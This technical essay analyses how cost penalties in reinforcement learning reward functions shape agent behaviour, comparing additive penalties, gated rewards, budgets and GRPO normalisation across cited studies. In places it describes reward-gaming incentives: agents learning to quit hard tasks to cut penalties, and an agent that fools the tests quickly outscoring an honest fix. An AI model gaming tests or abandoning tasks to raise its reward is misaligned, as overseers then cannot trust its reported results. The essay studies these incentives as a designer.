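Researchers in simulated control met this problem long before anyone trained language models as agents. In the Mountain Car task, a car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to build momentum. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, a standard version of the task, gives a reward of 100 for reaching the top and subtracts 0.1 times the square of the throttle at every step. The throttle runs from −1 to 1 and an attempt lasts at most 999 steps, so the penalty totals at most 99.9 and every success outscores every failure here too.

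Learners still often end up not moving. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) reports experiments in which the car learned either to reach the goal or to stay motionless at the bottom of the valley.

*GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how an energy cost can keep a learner from finding the goal in a task where a car must reach the top of a hill. Until the car first gets there, the learner sees only penalties, which it can reduce by not accelerating. Colas and colleagues ran a common algorithm, DDPG, 1,000 times with each of two ways of adding randomness. It reached the goal within 50,000 steps in 22% of runs with one and 42% with the other. A nearly random search that ignored the reward needed about 3,800 steps on average. However, they didn't run DDPG without the energy cost, and the random search also varied the car's behaviour differently, so the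 cost may explain only part of the gap.

Quitting the hard bug is the best strategy at λ = 0.02. In Mountain Car, by contrast, standing still is only the best behaviour the learner has found so far, and driving up the hill is better. A language model usually starts with some ability, but it can get stuck in the same way on hard tasks. In a group of ten quick patches on the hard variant, there is about a 48% chance that all ten fail, and the rollouts then differ only in the penalty subtracted from their reward.

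Effort costs can also work very well. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged robot in simulation with a reward at each time step that was roughly:

> reward = survival bonus − 20 × (distance from target speed) − 0.04 × energy used

The reward also included small penalties for drifting sideways and turning. The survival bonus was 20 times the target speed, so a motionless robot earned about zero per step, and a robot at the target speed earned the whole bonus minus its energy penalty. Without the bonus, nearly every step would have earned a negative reward, and the robot could have lost less by falling over, which ended the attempt.

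The robot first learned to stand still, after about 500 of 15,000 training rounds, and then began to walk. Moving on from standing still was much easier than in Mountain Car, because any movement towards the target speed immediately raised the robot's reward, whereas the Mountain Car learner gets no reward for a partial climb.

Fu and colleagues trained the robot separately for three speeds, and it learned to walk at the lowest, trot at the middle speed and bound at the highest, without examples of these gaits. At walking speed it used 30.7 units of energy per metre, compared with 87.0 for a conventional controller with a preset gait. At the highest speed the difference was much smaller, 90.7 against 93.9. When they removed the energy term, the robot tapped its feet rapidly, which moved it forward in simulation but could have burned out the motors of a real robot. This is good evidence that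 a reward that leaves out a cost can misdescribe the goal.

The energy term also replaced several narrower penalties. Earlier projects had penalized high torque, fast joint movement and foot slippage, and all three decreased during training even though the reward had no separate terms for them. This suggests penalizing use of the resource itself rather than behaviors that usually accompany waste. But the energy term produced good gaits only when the robot practised on uneven terrain. On flat ground, all ten training runs ended in unstable gaits.

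### Prices that depend on difficulty

If one price can't suit both easy and hard tasks, the designer can vary it. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, estimate difficulty during training from the share of rollouts that solve a task, and set the price accordingly:

> price per token = β × solve rate, but never less than β ÷ number of rollouts

β is a constant that sets the overall level. They describe the penalty as inversely related to the solve rate, but the formula multiplies by it, so easy tasks have the higher price. That is also what they intend.

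For the bug, a β of 0.022 gives a price of about 0.02 if the agent uses patch-and-test on the ordinary variant, and about 0.002 on the hard one. Patch-and-test is then the best strategy on both. More generally, if an agent always uses a strategy with success rate p and cost c, its average reward is:

> p − βpc = p × (1 − βc)

This is positive whenever βc is below 1, however small p is. Whether trying scores better than quitting therefore no longer depends on the task's difficulty, except where the minimum penalty weight applies. On a task that none of ten rollouts solved, the weight is still a tenth of its maximum, so the failure with the lowest cost still scores highest.

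Xiang and colleagues tested the method on a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had no tools:

| Benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2,326 | 646 | 81% | 80% |
| OlympiadBench | 3,309 | 2,107 | 47% | 51% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 3,906 | 2,254 | 22% | 24% |

The savings were largest on MATH-500, the easiest of the three benchmarks. However, the accuracy comparison favors the method because the tests cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens. The original model averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME, so it must often have reached the limit before giving an answer. Some of the gains on the harder benchmarks may come from answers that now finish within the limit.

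It's also unclear how much varying the penalty with difficulty contributed. The trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on its hardest problems as on its easiest, up from 2.41 before training. But another model, whose penalty didn't depend on difficulty, reached 4.57. Xiang and colleagues compared published models that differed in training data and settings, so the difference between the two models is weak evidence for their formula.

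The size of the penalty raises further doubts. The paper sets β at 0.0000001, so under the formula as printed, a 10,000-token answer to a problem the model always solves loses only 0.001. That is too little to matter when some rollouts succeed and others fail. But if training used GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, the penalty would matter a great deal when all rollouts succeed, because their rewards would differ only because of length and the division would scale up those tiny differences. The division would also cancel out the size of the per-token penalty, so varying it with difficulty would change little. This would explain why a β ten times smaller still worked on a second model, which then averaged 1,063 tokens on MATH-500 instead of 679.

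Other methods vary the penalty differently. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) applies no penalty until a group's accuracy reaches a threshold, then raises it as accuracy improves, so the model isn't penalized on tasks it can't yet solve. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) raises the penalty per token when the model's accuracy is above a reference level and lowers it when accuracy is below. This protects overall accuracy, but if the penalty per token is the same for every task at any given moment, the model could still save tokens by giving up on hard tasks.

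*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses answer length as a sign of difficulty. Its length term is 1 + α ÷ lengthᵞ, so each extra token reduces the term less as the answer grows. With γ = 1, going from 100 to 200 tokens reduces it about 5,000 times as much as going from 10,000 to 10,100. This avoids heavily penalizing long answers to hard questions, but it also barely penalizes rambling on an easy question once the answer is long enough.

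Solve rate is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. A task with broken tests has a solve rate of zero, so it gets the smallest penalty, and the agent has the least reason to stop working on it.

### A free allowance

A designer can also let the agent make a certain number of calls before the penalty starts. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, did this for models that carry out requests through tools such as calendars, shops and bank accounts. Their reward gives credit for covering the steps of a reference solution, and they noticed that this favours extra calls, since each call is another chance to match a step. They therefore added a penalty:

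> allowance = calls in the reference solution × 1.5, rounded up
>
> penalty = 0.5 × (calls beyond the allowance ÷ allowance)

If a task's reference solution takes four calls, a model can make six without penalty. A model that makes nine gets a penalty of 0.25, or 0.0375 after weighting, while the other parts of the reward add up to at most 1.3. The weighted penalty for one excess call also falls as tasks get longer, from 0.0125 on a four-call task to 0.005 on a ten-call task.

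An allowance of 12 calls would remove the incentive to quit in the bug example. With a penalty of λ = 0.02 for each call after the twelfth, patch-and-test's reward equals its success rate, 0.90 on the ordinary variant and 0.09 on the hard one, and it is the best strategy on both. Exhaustive search is penalized for 28 calls and earns far less.

But the allowance has to fit the task. Suppose only exhaustive search can fix a third bug, and it works half the time. Exhaustive search would then earn 0.50 − 0.56 = −0.06 on average, so the agent would do better to stop within its allowance and fail. Abdelaziz and colleagues could match the allowance to each task because they generated their tasks together with reference solutions. A developer who trains on real bug reports has the final patch but usually doesn't know how many calls an agent should need to find it.

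They also trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B with three versions of the penalty and tested it on three benchmarks of tool use:

| Version | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty beyond the allowance | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty beyond the reference solution | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

When the penalty allowed no calls beyond the number in the reference solution, it did more harm than good on two of the three benchmarks. A model often has to look something up before it can act, and this strict version penalizes any lookup that the reference solution didn't include. It also penalizes each excess call at least 1.5 times as heavily, because it divides the excess by the number of reference calls instead of the larger allowance. Some of the harm may therefore come from the heavier penalty and not from starting it at fewer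 calls.

The results come from one model, though, and the scores seem to vary a lot. When Abdelaziz and colleagues kept the reward the same but generated the training data with a different model, the BFCL score fell from 29.0 to 22.6, a drop about as large as the difference between the two penalties. The experiment gives some support for leaving slack, but another run could easily produce different results.

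### What a weighted sum cannot express

The reward R = s − λc is a weighted sum. It converts success and cost into the same unit at a fixed rate, and some goals don't fit that form.

One such goal is to put success strictly first, so that the number of calls matters only when two strategies succeed equally often. On the ordinary bug, any positive penalty below 0.0007 per call achieves this, but the hard variant needs one below 0.00007. However small the penalty, there could be a task on which the agent gives up a little success to save calls. Setting the penalty to zero prevents this, but then the reward doesn't favour whichever of two equally successful strategies makes fewer calls.

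I doubt that many designers really want strict priority.

Taken literally, it would justify a million calls to raise the success rate by one in a billion. A designer who objects to that gives some weight to the number of calls, even if very little.

A weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose the agent has another strategy for the ordinary bug, which takes eight calls and succeeds 75% of the time. It beats the quick patch only if λ is below 0.017, and it beats patch-and-test only if λ is above 0.0375. No value of λ meets both conditions, so the strategy is never selected, even though every strategy that succeeds more often also makes more calls. On a graph of success rate against calls, its point lies below the straight line from the quick patch to patch-and-test. Maximizing a weighted sum never selects a point below a line joining two other available strategies, and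 a frontier that contains such points is called non-convex.

If only averages matter, this is no loss, because an agent that used the quick patch on four bugs out of seven and patch-and-test on the other three would also average eight calls and would fix 78.6% of the bugs instead of 75%. But if every attempt must stay under ten calls, the mixture breaks the limit on three bugs out of seven, and the eight-call strategy is the best available.

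Tuning the penalty won't reliably produce the mixture either. At a penalty of 0.028 the best strategy makes 12 calls, and at 0.029 it makes five. A team that wants an average of eight will keep overshooting, at least on bugs like this one. Across bugs of varying difficulty, the best strategy switches at different penalties, so the average number of calls changes more smoothly.

Researchers disagree about how much such cases matter. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who hold that maximising a single number is general enough to describe what an intelligent agent does. Silver and his colleagues point out that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They treat learning with several separate rewards as a solution for special cases.

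Supporters of a single-number reward have a good reply to the eight-call example, because the number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the designer subtracts 1 from any attempt that makes more than ten calls and nothing from the rest, the eight-call strategy earns the most, at 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the quick patch and −0.10 for patch-and-test. The dent in the frontier is therefore a problem for a constant penalty per call, but not for every single-number reward.

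Goals about rates are harder to express. A designer may want an agent to fix at least 85% of bugs with as few calls as possible, but a fixed reward for single attempts can't state that goal directly, because the rate is measured over many attempts. The designer can adjust the penalty per call during training until the agent reaches the target rate. Constrained optimisation automates this adjustment.

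A designer can also keep the measurements separate. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Mountaincarcontinuous*, a version of the Mountain Car task, returns one reward for time and another for fuel, so the designer can compare several trade-offs before choosing one. But group-relative training requires a single number for each rollout to compute an advantage, so the designer must still decide how to combine the two rewards.

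## Paying for efficiency only when the task succeeds

An additive penalty charges for every attempt, so an agent can do best by quitting a hard task. A gated reward removes that incentive by multiplying success by an efficiency factor:

> R = s × f(c)

As before, s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The factor f(c) shrinks as the cost c grows, but a failed attempt earns 0 whether it took one call or a hundred. With f(c) = 1 − 0.02c, each call takes 0.02 off the reward for a fix. This gives the following average rewards on the invented bug:

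| Strategy | Efficiency factor | Average reward | Average reward, hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick patch (5 calls) | 0.90 | 0.630 | 0.063 |
| Patch and test (12 calls) | 0.76 | 0.684 | 0.068 |
| Exhaustive search (40 calls) | 0.20 | 0.184 | 0.018 |

Patch-and-test scores highest on both variants, whereas quitting scored highest on the hard one when the designer subtracted 0.02 for every call. As with discounting, a harder bug lowers every strategy's average by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. Patch-and-test is the best strategy for any penalty between about 0.0008 and 0.027 per call, however hard the bug is.

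These averages have the same form, p × (1 − βc), as those under the difficulty-dependent penalty that Xiang and colleagues used. Xiang and colleagues had to estimate each task's solve rate to set their penalty. A gate needs no estimate because it applies the penalty only when an attempt succeeds, which happens less often on hard tasks.

The factor has to stay above zero, though. With f(c) = 1 − 0.02c, a fix after 60 calls earns −0.2, so an agent that has made more than 50 calls earns more by failing. A gate also doesn't guarantee that training encourages every success. Suppose again that eight of ten rollouts fix the bug in five calls, one fixes it in 40 and one fails. The mean reward is 0.74, so the 40-call success has an advantage of −0.54, and training makes it less likely. Its advantage under the additive penalty was nearly the same, −0.516.

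Rewarding efficiency only when the task succeeds also relies heavily on the grader to judge success correctly. An agent that fools the tests in two calls earns a reward of 0.96, while one that makes an honest fix in 12 calls earns 0.76.

### How fast the reward should fall

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, used a gate to train a model with 7 billion parameters that either answers a question itself or passes it to one of a dozen other models, some far more expensive than others. Their reward is:

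> R = success × (K − λ × total cost of the models called)

K is a fixed bonus for success. One router was trained at each of three prices, λ = 1, 2 and 3, and a higher price didn't reliably make the router cheaper. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, the cost per question was 30% lower at λ = 2 than at λ = 1, but only 10% lower at λ = 3. The middle price gave the lowest cost on six of the eight benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, raising λ from 1 to 3 did cut the cost by about 73%, but accuracy fell from 71% to 61%.

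Qian and colleagues suggest that an extreme cost penalty hurts accuracy, and that training then changes spending unpredictably to recover it. But only one router was trained at each penalty, so ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the pattern. Training also didn't always beat choosing a good cheap model. On OlympiadBench, GPT-5-nano, used as a router without special training, scored 82% at little more than half the cost of the λ = 2 router, which scored 83%.

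Other designs still give some reward for a late success. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a model up to five turns and multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls as the model uses more of them. The factor has a minimum, so a correct answer on the last turn still earns more than a wrong one.

*FrogNano* (2026), a recipe for a small coding agent, lets the agent write N tokens without penalty and then reduces the reward for a fix slowly:

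> reward for a fix of n tokens = 1 − α × ln(n ÷ N), when n is above N

Each doubling of length beyond N lowers the reward by about 0.69α, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens lowers it as much as going from 20,000 to 40,000. An agent that solves the task but hits a limit on context, turns or time receives 0.5, and every failure receives 0. The recipe also discards groups in which all rollouts succeeded or all failed under the plain task reward, so length affects an update only when the group contains both successes and failures.

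A gate can also apply to a reward for more effort instead of less. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives search agents a bonus for making more tool calls, up to 30, but only if the answer earns some credit. This prevents an agent from collecting the bonus by searching endlessly and answering wrongly, but an agent that succeeds can still collect it for pointless calls, like those of Dong and colleagues' model, which wrote its answer first and used the tools afterwards.

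### The shortest success as the standard

A factor such as 1 − 0.02c takes more from a task that needs 40 calls than from one that needs five. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, instead compare each success with the shortest success on the same question. When their method, OTC-PO, runs on group-relative training, it multiplies the reward for a correct answer by:

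> factor = sin(π × m ÷ (m + n))

Here m is the number of calls in the rollout, and n is the fewest calls in any correct rollout for that question so far. A rollout with n calls has a factor of 1, one with 2n calls has a factor of 0.87, and one with 4n calls has a factor of 0.59. A separate formula covers questions that the model has answered correctly without any calls.

If only 40-call searches have ever fixed a bug, they earn the full reward. But if a quick patch happens to work once, n falls to 5, and a 40-call fix earns only 0.34 from then on, even if quick patches almost always fail. The gate limits the damage because failed patches still earn nothing. On the ordinary bug with n = 5, patch-and-test is more reliable but averages only 0.72, against 0.70 for the quick patch.

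Wang and colleagues also tried adding the efficiency factor to the reward for correctness instead of multiplying the two. The model then got more reward for making fewer calls, even when its answers were wrong. They give no figures, but this is the failure a gate should prevent.

They compared their reward with success-only training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The models could call a search engine:

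| Model and algorithm | Accuracy, success only | Accuracy, gated | Calls, success only | Calls, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 27.9% | 26.0% | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 31.2% | 36.5% | 1.80 | 1.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 38.0% | 38.3% | 3.74 | 1.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 34.1% | 36.6% | 2.11 | 1.01 |

However, the prompt in the gated runs also included an instruction to search only when necessary, so the reward may not account for the whole reduction in searches. Wang and colleagues left the prompt unchanged in a second set of experiments, in which models solved mathematics problems with a code interpreter. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.1 to 0.7 calls per problem on AIME 2024, and its accuracy stayed at 36.7%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model halved its calls, but its accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%.

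*AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that OTC-PO lowers a small model's accuracy by 14.2%. That figure matches the relative drop from 23.3% to 20.0% on AIME 2024, a difference of one problem out of 30.

*ToolSciVer* (2026) tested OTC-PO's efficiency factor more cleanly by changing only that part of the reward. It trained a model with and without the factor to check scientific claims against figures and tables. The factor reduced tool calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim and halved response length, while accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points on two benchmarks.

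Agents that make dozens of tool calls have more room to become efficient. In *SlimSearcher*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained web research agents with a reward that multiplies correctness by one factor for tool calls and another for tokens. Both factors compare a rollout with the most efficient successes in its group, and they fall much faster than OTC-PO's as use increases. A successful rollout with twice as many calls as the most efficient one has a tool-call factor of 0.54. If it also uses twice as many tokens, its reward falls to 0.29.

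Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the agent Tongyi-DeepResearch on efficient successful runs, then trained it with this reward. On GAIA, the average number of tool-call rounds per question fell from 20.6 to 10.6, and accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.9%. Fine-tuning alone slightly raised the number of rounds, to 21.8, so the whole reduction came during reinforcement learning. But their main comparison doesn't include an agent trained from the same starting point with a reward for success alone, so the gain in accuracy may come from the extra training rather than the efficiency factors.

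The main objection to this kind of standard is that it gets stricter as the agent's rollouts get shorter. The shortest success gets shorter too, so the reward favors further cuts. In a test by Ye and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter model trained with OTC-PO ended up making almost no tool calls.

### A bonus for stored successes

A developer can also apply the gate to stored attempts instead of new ones. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DEPO*, label each stored attempt as desirable or undesirable and train the model to produce more of the first and fewer of the second. Desirable attempts also get an efficiency bonus:

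> bonus = α₁ ÷ average tokens per step + α₂ ÷ number of steps

On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Llama-3.1-8B trained with the bonus succeeded in 50% of attempts and used 633 tokens on average. Trained without the bonus, the model succeeded in 48% and used 776 tokens. On BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms, the bonus raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 58% to 75% and cut its token use from 1,199 to 893.

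How the bonus achieves this is unclear. It is a constant inside an S-shaped function, so it changes only how strongly training reinforces an attempt. At the start of training, it slightly weakens the push towards the most efficient attempts. The labels already favoured shorter attempts, because desirable attempts had fewer than seven steps and undesirable ones had more than seven.

### A budget fixed before training

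Ye and colleagues, who had measured how many calls agents waste on GAIA, set a call budget and an evidence checklist for each task before training. Their method, CARE-PO, begins with a stored successful run of each training task. A judge model trims the run to its essential steps, and the number of steps left becomes the task's reference budget. The judge also lists the facts those steps must find, and these form the checklist. A second prompt checks whether an agent could finish within the budget. The 300 training tasks had stored runs of 7 to 12 calls, budgets of 3 to 5 calls, and checklists of two or three facts.

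CARE-PO calculates the cost of a rollout relative to this budget:

> u = (calls + repeated calls) ÷ budget + share of the evidence never found

An exact repeat of an earlier call therefore counts twice. The cost then determines the efficiency factor:

> efficiency factor = 1 + λ × tanh(γ × (1 − u))

In this formula, λ is not a price per call but the most that efficiency can add to or take off the reward for a success. Ye and colleagues set it at 0.5. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so the factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5 and equals 1 when u is 1. The setting γ makes the curve steeper at low effort than at high effort. For a task with a budget of four calls, an agent that finds all the evidence and repeats nothing has these factors:

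| Calls | u | Factor, low effort | Factor, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Near the budget, one more call reduces the reward 2.25 times as much at low effort as at high effort. Well beyond the budget, further calls barely change the reward, so at low effort a success after 20 calls receives almost the same reward as one after 12.

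The penalty for missing evidence makes guessing less attractive. An agent that guesses the right answer without any calls has found none of the evidence, so u is 1 and its reward is 1.00. An agent that finds all the evidence in two calls gets a higher reward. By contrast, OTC-PO would give the guess the highest possible reward and penalize every later search on that question. Under CARE-PO, a call that finds a new fact on the checklist never raises u, because Ye and colleagues kept only tasks whose budget is at least as large as the checklist.

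Failed rollouts can earn partial credit for evidence:

> reward for a failure = b × share of the evidence found × efficiency factor

The constant b has to be small enough that no failure ever outscores a success. The worst success has the lowest efficiency factor, so it earns 1 − λ. The best possible failure has found all the evidence and has the highest factor, so it earns b × (1 + λ). Keeping every failure below every success therefore requires:

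> b × (1 + λ) < 1 − λ, or b < (1 − λ) ÷ (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.5, the limit on b is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third. Ye and colleagues use 0.30 at high effort and less at low effort, so a failure earns at most 0.45 and a success at least 0.5. If b were 0.4, a failure could earn up to 0.6, and training could favour an agent that gathers evidence quickly and answers wrongly over a slower one that answers correctly. A larger λ pushes the agent harder to make fewer calls but allows less partial credit. At λ = 0.8, b would have to be below 0.11.

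In most training rollouts, a tag in the prompt specifies low or high effort, and the reward uses the matching curve. One model learns both settings, and the user chooses between them later. Each group contains the agent's own eight rollouts and the stored successful run, so if all eight fail, training can still move the model towards a run that worked.

### Results on GAIA and on shorter questions

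Ye and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on the 165 validation questions of GAIA. The agents searched the live web with a cap of 20 calls, and the figures are averages over three runs:

| Version | 4B model | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.5%, 8.27 calls | 40.2%, 8.26 calls | 51.3%, 10.66 calls |
| Budget stated in the prompt | not tested | 35.4%, 8.50 calls | not tested |
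| OTC-PO | 28.1%, 4.14 calls | 40.6%, 5.01 calls | 52.1%, 5.57 calls |
| CARE-PO, low effort | 31.9%, 5.01 calls | 39.8%, 3.42 calls | 57.4%, 5.20 calls |
| CARE-PO, high effort | 31.9%, 7.60 calls | 43.8%, 4.44 calls | 54.7%, 6.12 calls |

At low effort, the 9B model made 59% fewer calls than before training. Its success rate was 0.4 points lower, well within the variation between runs. It processed 67% less text per question, down from about 104,000 tokens to 35,000, because the model also rereads fewer earlier results in a shorter run. At high effort, its success rate was 3.6 points higher than before training, with 46% fewer calls.

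The effort setting controlled the number of calls at all three model sizes, but more calls improved success only for the 9B model. The 4B model solved the same number of questions at both settings, and the 27B model did better at low effort. Choosing high effort can therefore increase the number of calls without improving success.

Prompting a model to make fewer calls doesn't teach it which ones to drop. Telling the untrained 9B model its budget in the prompt lowered its success rate by 4.8 points and didn't save any calls. CARE-PO's low-effort tag reduced the untrained model's calls from 8.26 to 7.01, but its success rate fell to 37.0%.

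CARE-PO also removed some useful calls. Of the calls that the 9B model no longer made at low effort, the judge model classed 21% as necessary. This did little damage on GAIA but more on four benchmarks whose questions mostly need only two linked facts. The model lost accuracy on all four at both effort settings. On 2WikiMultihopQA, its accuracy fell from 75.8% before training to 70.4% at high effort and 63.2% at low effort. On Bamboogle, it fell by at least 17 points at low effort, to 43%.

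Ye and colleagues explain that two-step questions contain few wasted calls, so further cuts soon remove necessary ones. Their choice of training tasks probably also contributed. They kept only tasks whose stored run made at least twice as many calls as the budget, so the model was never trained on tasks with little to cut. But the 27B model was trained on the same tasks and showed no significant loss on any of the four benchmarks, and the 4B model improved on three of them at high effort.

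### Should failures cost anything?

A pure gate gives the agent no reason to abandon a nearly hopeless task. Suppose the agent has made 12 calls on the bug, its tests still fail, and there is a 1% chance that 28 more calls would fix it. Stopping earns 0, while continuing earns 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 on average, so the agent does better by continuing. With an additive penalty of 0.02 per call, the extra calls would subtract 0.56 from the reward and add only 0.01 on average, so stopping would be much better.

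The customer pays for failed attempts too. On the hard variant, patch-and-test takes about 133 calls per successful fix, because 91% of attempts fail. If a fix is worth only 50 calls, the agent should leave the bug alone, but the gated reward still favours trying. Failures also account for much of the waste in practice. Before training, the 9B model averaged 8.26 calls per question on GAIA, and 3.11 of those came from runs that hit the cap, nearly all of which failed.

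The argument for penalizing length only in successful attempts is that agents learn hard tasks by failing at them. *FrogNano* limits its penalty this way to avoid discouraging failed exploration, and Chen and colleagues want to preserve long reasoning on difficult tasks. If all ten rollouts in a group fail, a success-only penalty leaves the model unchanged, whereas a penalty added to every rollout's reward favors the one in which the agent gave up soonest.

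Chen and colleagues tested an extra term on undesirable attempts and found that it lowered success rates and increased token use by up to 46.5%. But this is weak evidence about penalizing inefficiency in failed attempts. Their term was largest for attempts with few steps and tokens, so it didn't penalize longer ones more. The undesirable attempts were also near misses, scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 out of 1.

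CARE-PO is better evidence, because over half of its savings at 9B came from runs that had hit the cap. Although its reward is gated, CARE-PO penalizes extra calls in some failed runs, because it multiplies partial credit by the efficiency factor. With a budget of four calls at high effort, an agent that finds all the evidence but answers wrongly earns 0.30 after four calls and 0.15 after 20. Habits probably carry over as well, since an agent that learns not to repeat searches when it succeeds may also repeat fewer when it fails.

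Ye and colleagues also trained the 9B model without the penalty for missing evidence. At low effort, failed rollouts then averaged 4.90 calls, up from 3.97 with the penalty, while successful ones stayed at 2.61 and the success rate hardly changed. So a penalty that falls mainly on failures saved calls without measurably lowering the success rate, at least for this model. But an agent that finds no evidence gets a reward of 0 however long it searches, so even CARE-PO doesn't directly reward it for giving up sooner.

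A small penalty for calls in failed attempts could fill this gap. Suppose that, in the invented bug example, the designer keeps the gate but subtracts 0.0005 per call from failed attempts, a fortieth of the penalty for successes. On the hard variant, patch-and-test still has the highest average reward, at 0.063, and quitting earns 0. But after 12 unsuccessful calls, making another 28 is worthwhile only if their chance of success is above about 6%. The agent would therefore try the hard bug but stop if the attempt was going badly. However, if all ten rollouts fail, group-relative training favours the one that quit first, even with a penalty this small.

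## Why cost terms can make training collapse

Under GRPO, a very small penalty per call can have as large an effect as one a hundred times higher, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every rollout in a group succeeds, the rewards differ only in their total penalties, and the division scales those differences up to the same size whatever the penalty per call.

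Suppose four rollouts fix the invented bug with 4, 8, 12 and 16 calls, and each call subtracts λ from the reward. The average is 10 calls and the standard deviation of the rewards is about 4.47λ, so λ cancels:

> advantage = λ × (10 − calls) ÷ (4.47 × λ) = (10 − calls) ÷ 4.47

| Calls | With the division, any price | Without it, λ = 0.02 | Without it, λ = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.34 | +0.12 | +0.0012 |
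| 8 | +0.45 | +0.04 | +0.0004 |
| 12 | −0.45 | −0.04 | −0.0004 |
| 16 | −1.34 | −0.12 | −0.0012 |

For comparison, a success-only reward gives each failure an advantage of −1 if half the group fails, so training discourages the 16-call fix more strongly than it discourages a failure in such a group. GRPO code usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If the penalty is tiny even compared with that constant, the cancellation no longer holds and the penalty has little effect.

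If all four rollouts fail, an additive penalty produces the same four advantages, so it pushes the agent just as strongly towards giving up early. A gated reward has no effect on such a group.

In a group with both successes and failures, the penalty on calls works roughly as the designer intended. Suppose λ is 0.001, two rollouts succeed with 8 and 16 calls, and two fail with 4 and 12. The successes have advantages of 1.008 and 0.992, so eight extra calls lower the advantage by 0.016. If the two failures had succeeded instead, eight extra calls would lower it by 1.79.

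All the rollouts in a group often have the same outcome. If an agent solves a task 95% of the time, all 16 rollouts in a group succeed 44% of the time. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained a reasoning model with a strict length limit. At first, all 16 answers earned nothing on nearly half of the problems. Later in training, all 16 earned full reward on about 40% of them.

The push towards fewer calls also doesn't weaken as the agent learns to make fewer. If four successful rollouts make 4, 4, 4 and 5 calls, the last has an advantage of −1.73, although it makes only one more call than the others.

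Because the same model handles every task, a habit of making few calls can spread from easy bugs to hard ones. Training should eventually correct this by discouraging the failures it causes. But if all rollouts on the hard bugs fail, a gated reward gives the model no signal for correcting the habit, and an additive penalty reinforces it by favoring the failed rollouts that made the fewest calls.

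### A brevity bonus in a small reasoning model

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) produced such collapses under controlled conditions in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, without tools, for 1,200 updates of standard GRPO with 16 answers per problem. Correct answers received a reward of 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. Wrong answers received a length-based penalty with a weight of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. They ran the zero-weight version twice.

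Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 and used 5,553 tokens per answer. The table gives its accuracy and tokens during training:

| Weight on wrong answers | Update 400 | Update 800 | Update 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
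| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

Every run with a length penalty on wrong answers collapsed, even when the penalty's weight was 30 times smaller than the bonus. Lee and colleagues conclude that these penalties are the main cause. They argue that advantages grow without limit when all answers are wrong and similar in length, but GRPO prevents this by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Their formula gives advantages of exactly 1 and −1 in a group of two, and no advantage can exceed 3.9 in a group of 16. Their conclusion doesn't depend on unlimited growth, though, because a penalty of 0.01 can still produce advantages as large as a penalty of 0.10 when every answer in the group is wrong.

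A bigger problem is that their printed formula has the opposite effect from the one they describe. It subtracts the weight times (1 − length ÷ limit) from wrong answers, so the shortest wrong answers lose the most. If they trained with that formula, the term favoured longer failures and should have slowed the collapse. The results fit the formula better than the description, because collapse came later at higher weights. It began at update 600 with a weight of 0.01, at 800 with 0.05 and at 1,000 with 0.10, while the second run without the term collapsed at update 600. If so, the brevity bonus for correct answers caused the collapse, although one of the five runs did not collapse. But each non-zero weight had only one run, so the order could be chance.

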